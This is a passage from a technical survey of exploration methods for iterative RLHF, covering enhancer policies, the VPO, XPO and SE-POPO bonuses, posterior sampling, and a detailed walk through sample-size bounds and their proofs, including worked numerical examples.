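$$\phi(x,\pi_t^1)-\phi(x,\pi^*) = \big[\phi(x,\pi_t^1)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] - \big[\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

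New comparisons pair a response from the main agent with one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so they provide direct information about the first bracket. They do the same for the second bracket only once the main agent resembles $\pi^*$. Until then, the offline data have to cover the second bracket.

Option II is for a learner without such data. The enhancer maximizes the uncertainty relative to the main agent,

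$$\pi_t^2 = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_t}\ \beta\sum_{i=1}^m \big\|\phi(x_{t,i},\pi)-\phi(x_{t,i},\pi_t^1)\big\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}},$$

over the restricted set

$$\Pi_t=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi:\ \eta\sum_{i=1}^m \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_{t,i})\,\|\,\pi_t^1(\cdot\mid x_{t,i})\big)\ \le\ \beta\sum_{i=1}^m \big\|\phi(x_{t,i},\pi)-\phi(x_{t,i},\pi_t^1)\big\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{t,m}$ is the difference covariance matrix of the earlier rounds with the sum divided by $m$, and $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{d\log(T/\delta)/(\kappa^2 m)}$. Dividing by $m$ makes the norm larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$ and the width $\beta$ smaller by the same factor, so their product is the same as with the undivided matrix. The constraint permits a move away from the main agent only when the information gained is large enough to justify it. The main agent always satisfies the constraint, with zero on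 both sides, so the set is never empty. Xiong and colleagues' pseudocode averages the KL divergence over $d_0$ but sums the uncertainty over the batch. Their proof sums both over the batch, as above.

### Why the optimal policy stays in the search set

Xiong and colleagues prove in their Lemma 4 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ belongs to $\Pi_t$ in every round. The proof starts from the fact that $\pi^*$ is at least as good as the main agent at every prompt $x$:

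$$0 \le \langle\theta^*,\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_t^1)\rangle - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^1\|\pi_0).$$

Write $\theta^*$ as $(\theta^*-\theta_t)+\theta_t$. The terms with $\theta_t$ and the two penalties together give the difference between the policies' estimated regularized values. Since $\pi_t^1$ is the Gibbs policy of $\theta_t$, this difference equals $-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t^1)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the confidence bound limit the remaining term, so

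$$\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t^1(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le \beta\,\big\|\phi(x,\pi^*)-\phi(x,\pi_t^1)\big\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}}.$$

Summing over the batch gives the constraint that defines $\Pi_t$. The argument can fail only if the confidence bound fails, and the bound holds in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The set $\Pi_t$ also contains the best policy for every reward within the confidence bound, and with high probability the true reward is one of these. For two Gibbs policies with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta_t$, $\eta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions equals $\langle\theta-\theta_t,\ \phi(x,\pi_\theta)-\phi(x,\pi_t^1)\rangle$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the constraint therefore holds whenever $\theta$ satisfies the confidence bound $\|\theta-\theta_t\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}}\le\beta$.

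The guarantee needs this membership because the learner does not know $\pi^*$. The bound from the previous section says that the main agent loses at most $\beta$ times the average norm of $\phi(x,\pi_t^1)-\phi(x,\pi^*)$, which the learner can neither compute nor test directly. But the enhancer maximizes the same norm over a set that contains $\pi^*$. Hence

$$\sum_{i=1}^m\big\|\phi(x_{t,i},\pi^*)-\phi(x_{t,i},\pi_t^1)\big\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}} \le \sum_{i=1}^m\big\|\phi(x_{t,i},\pi_t^2)-\phi(x_{t,i},\pi_t^1)\big\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}}.$$

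The right-hand side involves only policies the learner samples from. If it is small, the main agent is already close to optimal, and if it is large, the new batch adds data in a direction where the learner had little before.

This inequality would also hold if the enhancer searched all of $\Pi$, since $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$ by assumption. By the lemma, the learner can search a smaller set that still contains $\pi^*$. A smaller set can make the right-hand side smaller, and it limits how bad the enhancer's responses are. The main agent's advantage over the enhancer is at most $2\beta$ times the norm of their feature difference. One $\beta$ comes from the reward error and the other from the KL divergence that the constraint allows. The enhancer therefore also approaches $\pi^*$ as the uncertainty shrinks, which matters when users, rather than paid annotators, see the responses.

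### Which enhancer the rule picks

The learner in the earlier example has 100 comparisons along the first feature axis and 4 along the second, so $\Sigma_D$ has diagonal entries 101 and 5. Suppose one prompt has three possible responses, O, X and Y, with features $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their estimated rewards are equal, and the main agent and the reference policy both give them probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

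One candidate enhancer moves probability 0.25 from O to X, and another moves the same amount from O to Y. Both have a KL divergence of 0.17 from the main agent. The move toward X has norm $0.25/\sqrt{101}\approx0.025$ and the move toward Y has norm $0.25/\sqrt5\approx0.112$, so the rule ranks the Y candidate higher. With $\eta=0.5$, the KL penalty for either move is 0.087. If $\beta$ were 1, the constraint would exclude the X candidate and admit the Y candidate.

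The width computed earlier for this example is 11.4. When $B=1$, no parameter is farther than $\sqrt{101}\approx10$ from the current estimate of zero, so the constraint excludes no policies and $\Pi_t$ is the whole class. The best enhancer in that class gives Y about 73% of the time.

A hundred comparisons between the main agent and this enhancer add about 61 to the second diagonal entry. Under Option I, both responses would come from the same distribution here, but they often differ by chance, so a hundred comparisons still add about 38. The gap is much wider when the informative response is rare. If Y has probability 1% under the reference and $\eta=0.1$, a hundred comparisons add about 2 under Option I and about 99 under Option II. Later work shows that chance variation can be enough in some settings, without a designed enhancer.

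The learner can compute the norm exactly when the reward is linear in fixed features, but still has to maximize the norm over policies. The uncertainty has no closed form for a neural network whose features change during training, so Xiong and colleagues use heuristics in that case, such as taking the best of several main-agent responses.

### An enhancer without the KL constraint

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, keeps the enhancer but drops the constraint. In round $k$ the enhancer is

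$$\hat\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \Big\|\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\phi(x,\pi)-\phi(x,\pi_{k-1})\big]\Big\|^2_{\Sigma_k^{-1}},$$

and the learner compares one of its responses with one from the previous policy $\pi_{k-1}$. Jia calls this step reward-agnostic exploration, because the formula contains no reward estimate. A second step then updates the policy:

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R_k}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x,\pi)-r(x,\pi_{k-1})\big],$$

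where $r(x,\pi)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses and $\mathcal R_k$ contains every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum. Keeping the old policy gives a value of zero, so the new policy is never worse than the old one as long as $\mathcal R_k$ contains the true reward. Jia describes this step as exploration too, but the inner minimum makes it a cautious update, similar to the pessimism used for offline data.

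For linear rewards, Jia proves a regret of order $d\sqrt K/\kappa$ over $K$ single comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and the parameter bound (Jia's $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the one used here). About $d^2/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons therefore produce a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. A lower bound of order $d\sqrt K$ shows that the dependence on $d$ and $K$ is nearly optimal, but it has no factor $1/\kappa$. The objective is expected reward with no KL penalty, so the theorem does not bound the suboptimality in $J$.

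The practical version is closer to the linear theory than most. Jia puts a linear output layer on a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, so the features stay fixed and the covariance matrix is well defined. Jia then alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward model instead of solving the min–max problem exactly. The developer must also train a second language model, the enhancer, in every round.

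### Optimism in the DPO loss

A different approach leaves out the explicit enhancer and makes the reward estimate optimistic. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the learner favors one under which a very good policy would exist. It then either finds that policy or collects labels that correct the estimate. In symbols, the learner maximizes

$$\ell_D(r)+\alpha\,V(r),\qquad V(r)=\max_\pi J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\eta\log Z_r(x),$$

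where $J_r$ is the regularized value with reward $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. As written, this problem has no solution. Adding a large constant to the reward raises $V$ without limit and leaves the likelihood as it was.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, remove the ambiguity by requiring the average reward under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ to be zero. Averaging $r=\eta\log(\pi_r/\pi_0)+\eta\log Z_r$ over that policy's responses then gives $V(r)=-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\log(\pi_r/\pi_0)$. Substituting this turns the optimistic objective into a DPO loss with one more term:

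$$\min_\pi\ L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0,\,a\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}.$$

The new term lowers the probability of responses typical of $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$, and the resulting method is called VPO. Reversing the term's sign gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, arrived independently at nearly the same loss. In XPO the learner solves

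$$\min_\pi\ \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde a_i\mid x_i)+L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi),$$

where $\tilde a_i$ is the response to prompt $x_i$ that came from the reference policy. Apart from the scale of $\alpha$, this is VPO's loss with $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}=\pi_0$ and a sample in place of the expectation. A third method from the same month, Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), also fits this form according to Cen and colleagues, with yet another calibration policy.

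VPO samples both responses from the current policy, while XPO samples one from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, as in Option I. Xie and colleagues warn that XPO can stop exploring if both responses come from the current policy and $\eta$ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses.

Their guarantee needs neither linear rewards nor a reference with good coverage. It depends instead on a coverability constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every response at least $1/C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. If rewards span a range $R$, the number of comparisons needed for suboptimality $\epsilon$ grows like

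$$e^{4R}\,\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to polynomial factors in the reward bounds and logarithms. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for VPO with linear rewards, but Xie and colleagues point out that those depend exponentially on the KL parameter. They also note that SELM came without a sample-size guarantee.

XPO's main theoretical advantage is that it avoids that exponential. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with only two responses, where the reference policy rarely gives the better one. For $\eta$ below about 0.087, they prove that online DPO without a bonus can, with constant probability, remain at least 1/8 suboptimal for the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\eta)}$ comparisons. This is only 6 comparisons at $\eta=0.05$ but about 134,000 at $\eta=0.01$, so the result matters much more for very small KL weights than for moderate ones.

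All these losses are differentiable, and a developer can add the bonus to existing DPO code in one line, but the guarantee for XPO assumes an exact minimizer. For policies with linear rewards, $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is convex in $\theta$ and $\log\pi_\theta$ is concave, so their sum can have several local minima. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as $\eta$ falls, and they most want the bonus when $\eta$ is small.

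### Drawing the reward from its posterior

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, explores through randomness. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameter, draws one value from it and acts as if that value were correct. Where the data are sparse, the draws vary widely, and so do the actions. In the two-axis example, the usual large-sample formula gives a spread of about 0.2 along the first axis and about 1 along the second, where the data are sparser.

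Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, analyse this rule for a learner that starts from a dataset of comparisons. In their model there are $K$ actions, each described by a feature vector. In each round the learner chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\ \langle\tilde\theta_t,a\rangle,\qquad \tilde\theta_t\sim P(\theta\mid D_t).$$

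The model also includes two parameters for the original annotator's competence. One measures how consistently the annotator chose the better action, and the other measures how close the annotator's idea of the reward was to the true reward.

Their bound applies to regret averaged over the prior. Suppose the offline comparisons narrow the candidates to a set of expected size $k$ that contains the best action with probability $1-\epsilon$. Then the bound over $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{Tk\ln k}$ plus a term proportional to $T\epsilon$, so good offline comparisons reduce the exploration needed later.

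The result does not transfer directly to iterative RLHF because, after the initial dataset, Agnihotri and colleagues give the learner numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and they use no KL penalty. One could draw $\tilde\theta_t$ from a posterior based on comparisons and use its Gibbs policy as the enhancer, but their theorem does not cover that variant. The exact posterior after Bradley–Terry comparisons is also hard to compute because it has no convenient form. Their practical version approximates it by minimizing a randomly perturbed loss (bootstrapping).

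### When one response nearly always wins

All the guarantees for comparisons so far depend exponentially on the reward range. This dependence appears as $e^{4R}$ for XPO and through $1/\kappa^2$ for GSHF and Jia's method. Xie and colleagues considered it intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute this scaling to the choice of the second response. When the second response is much worse than the first, labels give little information about how good the first one is. For example, a first response with a reward advantage of 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and one with an advantage of 6 wins 99.8%. If the second response were instead as good as the weaker of these two, their win rates would be 50% and 73%. If this explanation is right, Option I and XPO learn less from each label as the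 policy improves, because both keep drawing the second response from the reference policy.

Their method, SE-POPO, changes both the bonus and the opponent. The bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against a sampling policy $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$ instead of a high predicted value:

$$\max_\pi\ -L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\substack{x\sim d_0,\ a\sim\pi\\ a'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}}\ \sigma\!\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_0(a'\mid x)}\right).$$

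Chen and colleagues draw the first response of each pair from the current policy and the second from $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$, which starts as the reference policy and stays fixed for many iterations. They then replace $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$ with the resulting policy and repeat the process about $R$ times.

The repetition works because of an inequality between rewards and win rates. Let $a^*$ be the best response to a prompt. If $a$ is better than the opponent $a'$ by at most 1, then

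$$r^*(a^*)-r^*(a)\ \le\ 20R\,\big[P(a^*\text{ beats }a')-P(a\text{ beats }a')\big].$$

Against a strong enough opponent, a small shortfall in win rate means a small shortfall in reward, with a factor of $R$ instead of the exponential factor in earlier analyses. This may not hold against a weak opponent, but a policy with a nearly optimal win rate must still beat that opponent by a constant amount of reward. Each stage therefore raises the opponent's reward by a constant, and about $R$ stages are enough to reach a strong enough opponent.

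The resulting sample size is of order $dR^7\log|\mathcal R|/\epsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. The factor $R^7$ is still large. At a range of 5, it is about 78,000, while $1/\kappa^2$ is about 23,000. At a range of 10, $R^7$ is 10 million and $1/\kappa^2$ is about 490 million. Xiong and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. If the learner enforces that range, the exponential factor $1/\kappa^2$ is only about 26, so removing it would help little.

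Chen and colleagues also assume that the preference probability itself is linear in known features of the pair, whereas in the model used here the reward is linear and the probability is a sigmoid of it. An appendix to their paper extends the result to a more general complexity measure. They let $\eta$ shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of iterations and measure reward without the KL penalty, so the result concerns the case where that penalty vanishes.

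For a neural network, the exact bonus requires new samples from the current policy at every gradient step, but no new labels. Chen and colleagues found this too slow, and reweighting old samples performed very poorly. They replaced the bonus with $\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\,\sigma(-\eta\log(\pi(a'\mid x)/\pi_0(a'\mid x)))$, which needs samples only from $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$. They prove that the two differ by at most a constant times $\eta$, so the regret bound keeps its form. Like XPO's term, the replacement lowers the probability of the opponent's responses.

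### Measured effects of the exploration terms

Xie and colleagues ran the most direct ablation of a bonus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with XPO and again with $\alpha=0$, leaving everything else the same. Chen and colleagues later compared iterative DPO, XPO and SE-POPO with a different preference model as annotator. The scores after the third round were:

| Experiment | Measure | No bonus | XPO | SE-POPO |
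|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 27.33 | 29.35 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.93 | 75.97 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Win rate on held-out prompts (%) | 72.37 | 73.01 | 73.33 |
| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 36.10 | 38.23 | 40.12 |
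| Chen and colleagues | MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average response length on AlpacaEval 2 | 2257 | 2346 | 2358 |

XPO gains about two points on AlpacaEval 2 in both experiments, which is some evidence that the gain is real. But Xie and colleagues caution that runs with different random seeds can differ by three to four points on the two chat benchmarks. XPO was also slightly behind on both after the first round. Chen and colleagues argue that the fairest test uses the same annotator in training and evaluation. On that test, with held-out prompts, SE-POPO beats plain DPO by less than one point. The bonuses also make responses slightly longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the form of the added term. SE-POPO changes both the opponent and the bonus, so we cannot tell from its results how much each change contributes.

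Jia tested the enhancer by removing it and drawing both responses from the previous policy. This lowered final accuracy on the four benchmarks plotted. Replacing the min–max update with ordinary reward fitting and policy optimization caused a larger drop. Jia gives these results only as learning curves, without numbers.

Chen and colleagues also ran iterative DPO without any bonus, changing only the source of the second response. When both responses came from the current policy, the model's win rate against the initial model was 86.95% after the second round and 91.24% after the third. When the second response came from the initial model, the win rates were 86.83% and 89.44%. They report that average reward also improved more with both responses from the current policy. Their printed third-round averages show the opposite, $-2.63$ with both responses from the current policy and $-0.02$ with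 the second from the initial model. These two entries are probably swapped, since their main results give $-0.02$ for ordinary iterative DPO.

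## The guarantee for the two-policy algorithm

With the uncertainty-maximizing enhancer (Option II), the learner can start without offline data and still find a nearly optimal policy. In their Theorem 3, Xiong and colleagues prove that batches of

$$m = \frac{d}{\kappa^2\epsilon^2}$$

comparisons are enough if the learner collects about $d\log d$ of them. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, the main agent of some round $t_0$ then satisfies

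$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{t_0}^1)\ \lesssim\ \epsilon-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{t_0}^1(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The total number of comparisons, $mT$, is of order $d^2/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ up to logarithms. The sign $\lesssim$ hides constants and also some logarithms.

### The sample size in numbers

With $d=10$ features, a target of $\epsilon=0.1$ and reward differences of at most 1, we have $\kappa=0.197$. Ignoring the hidden constants, each batch has about 25,900 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues set the number of batches to the smallest whole number $n$ with $n\ge d\log n$. Literally, this is $n=1$, because $\log 1=0$, and the learner would stop after one batch. The proof needs the smallest $n$ from which the inequality always holds. For $d=10$ the inequality fails from 2 to 35 and holds from 36 onward, so $T=36$ and the total is about 930,000 comparisons.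 Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples this total, and doubling $d$ multiplies it by five.

Meta collected a similar number of comparisons for *Llama 2*, about 1.4 million, but in only 14 weekly batches. The batches generally grew as more annotators joined. The two totals are similar because the calculation here uses $d=10$. The last layer of a large language model has thousands of coordinates, and with $d=4096$ the same formulas give about 460 billion comparisons. The guarantee is useful for such models only if a few feature directions account for most of the reward.

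The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses or the size of the policy network. Xiong and colleagues see this as an advantage of fitting a reward, since a small model can score text for sentiment or politeness, while generating good text takes a large one. In the linear setting, however, this does not favor a separate reward model over DPO, because DPO fits the same $d$ parameters.

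### The log-determinant argument

The proof first limits how often the two policies can differ in a direction that earlier batches have barely tested. Write $z=\phi(x,a^1)-\phi(x,a^2)$ for the feature difference of a random comparison in round $t$, and let $M_t=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$. The matrix

$$\tilde\Sigma_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}M_s$$

is the expected version of the learner's matrix $\Sigma_{t,m}$. The quantity to control is the average uncertainty between the main agent and the enhancer,

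$$\psi_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big\|\phi(x,\pi_t^1)-\phi(x,\pi_t^2)\big\|_{\tilde\Sigma_t^{-1}}.$$

Each batch raises the determinant of this matrix:

$$\det\tilde\Sigma_{t+1}=\det\tilde\Sigma_t\cdot\det\!\big(I+\tilde\Sigma_t^{-1/2}M_t\tilde\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\big)\ \ge\ \det\tilde\Sigma_t\,\big(1+\mathrm{tr}(\tilde\Sigma_t^{-1}M_t)\big)\ \ge\ \det\tilde\Sigma_t\,(1+\psi_t^2).$$

The first inequality holds because $\prod_i(1+\mu_i)\ge1+\sum_i\mu_i$ for nonnegative eigenvalues $\mu_i$. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) uses this step for rounds that add several vectors at once. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) extends the lemma to arbitrary positive semidefinite matrices, which include $M_t$ because it is an average of outer products. The second inequality holds because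 the trace is the average of $\|z\|^2_{\tilde\Sigma_t^{-1}}$, and averaging feature differences before taking the norm cannot increase the result.

The determinant cannot grow indefinitely. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the trace of $\tilde\Sigma_{T+1}$ is at most $d\lambda+4T$, and for a given trace the determinant is largest when all eigenvalues are equal. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

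$$\sum_{t=1}^T\log(1+\psi_t^2)\ \le\ \log\frac{\det\tilde\Sigma_{T+1}}{\det(\lambda I)}\ \le\ d\log\Big(1+\frac{4T}{\lambda d}\Big)=:\Gamma_T.$$

This is a form of the elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool in bandit theory. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) gives an alternative proof of the lemma.

No term of the sum is negative, so at least one is no larger than the average. Some round $t_0$ therefore has

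$$\psi_{t_0}^2\le e^{\Gamma_T/T}-1,$$

which is at most 1.72 once $T\ge\Gamma_T$. In geometric terms, a batch in a poorly tested direction multiplies the determinant by a large factor, and with $d$ directions this can happen only a limited number of times.

Averaging logarithms matters in this proof. The more common version of the lemma bounds the sum of the squared norms, and *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) states it with an extra factor $\max(1,X^2/\lambda)$, where $X$ is the maximum length of the vectors. The theorem sets $\lambda$ proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so this factor would grow like $1/\epsilon^2$ and cancel the learner's entire gain from larger batches.

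### From a small uncertainty to a good policy

The main agent's suboptimality is at most

$$\beta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big\|\phi(x,\pi_t^1)-\phi(x,\pi^*)\big\|_{\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}}.$$

This expression contains the unknown optimal policy and the sampled matrix, while $\psi_t$ contains the enhancer and the expected matrix. The proof gets from one to the other in four steps:

1. It replaces the average over all prompts by the average over the batch. The main agent and the matrix are already fixed when the learner draws the prompts, so Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on the error of a sample average, limits the cost to $\frac{2}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$.
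2. It replaces $\pi^*$ by the enhancer. By Lemma 4 the search set contains $\pi^*$, so the enhancer's uncertainty over the batch is at least as large.
3. It replaces the sampled matrix by the expected one. A concentration lemma gives $\Sigma_{t,m}^{-1}\preceq3\tilde\Sigma_t^{-1}$, which multiplies the norm by at most $\sqrt3$.
4. It returns from the batch to the average over all prompts, at a similar cost to the first step, and arrives at $\psi_t$.

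The printed proof has two repairable flaws here. One is that it omits the range factor $2/\sqrt\lambda$ from the term for the first step. In the example, with $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this factor is 7.8, and the term is 0.066 instead of 0.008. For the theorem's choice of $m$ and $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ cancels from the corrected term, which is then of order $B\kappa/\sqrt d$. Since $\beta$ is proportional to $\epsilon$, this term does not change the rate.

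The other flaw is in the fourth step. Xiong and colleagues write the sampling bound for $\pi^*$, which does not depend on the prompts, but apply it to the enhancer, which the learner picks after seeing them. The proof needs a bound that holds for every policy in the class at once. With $d$ parameters, such a bound is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$ and a logarithm, but the resulting term is again lower-order. Prompts also need no labels, so the learner could choose the enhancer using many more prompts than it sends to annotators.

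It remains to insert the width of the confidence bound. With the theorem's $m$ and $\lambda=d\log(T/\delta)/(m\kappa^2B^2)$,

$$\beta=C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(T/\delta)}{\kappa^2m}+\lambda B^2}=C\epsilon\sqrt{1+\Big(1+\frac1d\Big)\log\frac T\delta}.$$

The guaranteed suboptimality at $t_0$ is thus $\epsilon$ times constants and the square root of a logarithm. These factors are substantial. In the example with $C=1$, $\beta$ is about 0.29 and the bound on $\psi_{t_0}$ is 1.9. With the factor $\sqrt3$, the guaranteed suboptimality is nearly 1, which is the whole range of the reward. Lowering it to 0.1 with all factors included would require roughly a hundred times as many comparisons per batch.

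### The regularizer and the number of batches

Whether $d\log d$ batches are enough depends on $\lambda$. Inserting $m=d/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\epsilon^2\log(T/\delta)}{B^2},\qquad \Gamma_T=d\log\Big(1+\frac{4TB^2}{d\,\epsilon^2\log(T/\delta)}\Big).$$

For small $\epsilon$, $\Gamma_T$ is about $2d\log(1/\epsilon)$, which the condition $T\ge d\log T$ does not bound. If $T$ stays fixed as $\epsilon$ falls, the bound on $\psi_{t_0}$ grows like $\epsilon^{-d/T}$, and the guaranteed suboptimality falls only like $\epsilon^{1-d/T}$. To keep the factor $\epsilon^{-d/T}$ constant, the learner needs on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ batches.

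The table shows the effect for $d=10$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Target $\epsilon$ | Batches by the printed rule | Bound on $\psi_{t_0}$ with that many | Batches needed for $T\ge\Gamma_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 1.9 | 58 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 3.9 | 110 |
| 0.001 | 36 | 7.5 | 159 |

The total number of comparisons remains of the same order, because the theorem gives it only up to logarithmic factors. At $\epsilon=0.1$, 58 batches contain about 1.5 million comparisons in total.

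The extra logarithm arises because a large batch adds a lot of data in one step. Before the division by $m$, the regularizer in the example is equivalent to about 1,700 comparisons with a unit difference in every direction. This number does not depend on $\epsilon$, but the batch grows from 25,900 comparisons at $\epsilon=0.1$ to 2.6 million at $\epsilon=0.01$, so the first batch in a new direction raises the determinant by a much larger factor. A larger $\lambda$ would shrink the logarithm but widen the confidence bound through the term $\lambda B^2$. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) derives a logarithm of the same form for Bayesian bandits, with the prior variance in place of $1/\lambda$.

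### Finding the good round

The theorem guarantees that one of the $T$ main agents is good but does not identify which one. Xiong and colleagues choose the best one on a validation set, and their sample size does not count any labels needed for that step. In their experiments, a reward model acts as the annotator, so they can score each policy directly. With human annotators, the learner sees only which response wins each comparison.

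A rough calculation suggests that the learner would need many of these labels. Estimating the win rates of 36 policies against a common opponent to within $\kappa\epsilon\approx0.02$, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,400 comparisons per policy, or 340,000 in all, which is more than a third of the 930,000 used for training. Win rates are also an imperfect substitute for average reward, because the sigmoid is curved. The learner would still have to subtract each policy's KL penalty, which it can estimate from log-probabilities.

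In the exact linear model, the learner doesn't need validation. The first two steps of the proof apply to every round, so the uncertainty between the main agent and the enhancer, averaged over the batch, bounds that round's suboptimality up to the sampling error. To satisfy the theorem's bound, the learner can compute this average for each round and return the main agent from the round where it is smallest.

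If the enhancer searches the whole policy class, the last main agent also has a guarantee. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the last main agent and $\pi^*$ is at most the sum of their distances from the main agent of round $t_0$. The enhancer of that round was at least as far from its main agent as either of these policies, and later data can only reduce the norm. Apart from prompt-sampling errors, the bound for the last policy is therefore at most twice the bound for the best round. For a neural network, the learner cannot compute this norm exactly, so developers still need validation.

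### Errors in the optimization

The theorem assumes that the learner computes the maximum-likelihood fit, the Gibbs policy and the enhancer exactly in each round. PPO can approximate the Gibbs policy, but Dong and colleagues describe it as hard to tune even in the best case. It also requires keeping the policy, a value network, the reward model and the reference model in memory at the same time.

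The earlier decomposition shows how an inexact policy affects the result. If training produces $\tilde\pi$ instead of the Gibbs policy $\pi_t^1$, the bound increases by

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_t^1(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

and the uncertainty then refers to $\tilde\pi$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a divergence of 1 already uses up the whole tolerance. Xiong and colleagues cite divergences above 25 between a trained model and its starting point, so training would have to come quite close to the exact solution. Developers cannot easily check this, because the divergence contains the unknown normalizer $Z(x)$.

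The theorem is less sensitive to errors in the enhancer. An enhancer that reaches only half the maximum uncertainty doubles the main part of the bound. The policy the learner finally deploys need not resemble the enhancer.

### Updating after every comparison

Theorem 4 covers the fully sequential case, $m=1$, and counts the suboptimality of both policies:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{ave}}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{2J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t^1)-J(\pi_t^2)}{2}\ \lesssim\ \beta\sqrt{Td}\ \approx\ \frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{T\log(T/\delta)},$$

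with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Xiong and colleagues also subtract a KL term, as in Theorem 3.

The proof bounds the main agent's loss in each round by $\beta$ times the smaller of 1 and the uncertainty. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of these capped uncertainties by the square root of the product of $T$ and the sum of their squares. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of squares to about $6d\log(1+T/(d\lambda))$. As shown earlier, the enhancer adds at most $2\beta$ times the uncertainty in each round, so it does not change the order of the bound.

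Dividing by $T$ gives an average suboptimality of about $d/(\kappa\sqrt T)$, which falls to $\epsilon$ after $d^2/(\kappa^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is 259,000 comparisons in the example. The batch version needs 3.6 times as many labels but updates the model 36 times instead of 259,000. For language models, the fewer updates are clearly worth the extra labels, and later algorithms need even fewer rounds. The sequential bound has the advantage of covering the average round, so a policy drawn at random from the run is good in expectation.

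### The hybrid bound

Theorem 2 concerns Option I, where the second response comes from a fixed policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the learner begins with $n_{\mathrm{off}}$ offline comparisons. For some round $t_0$,

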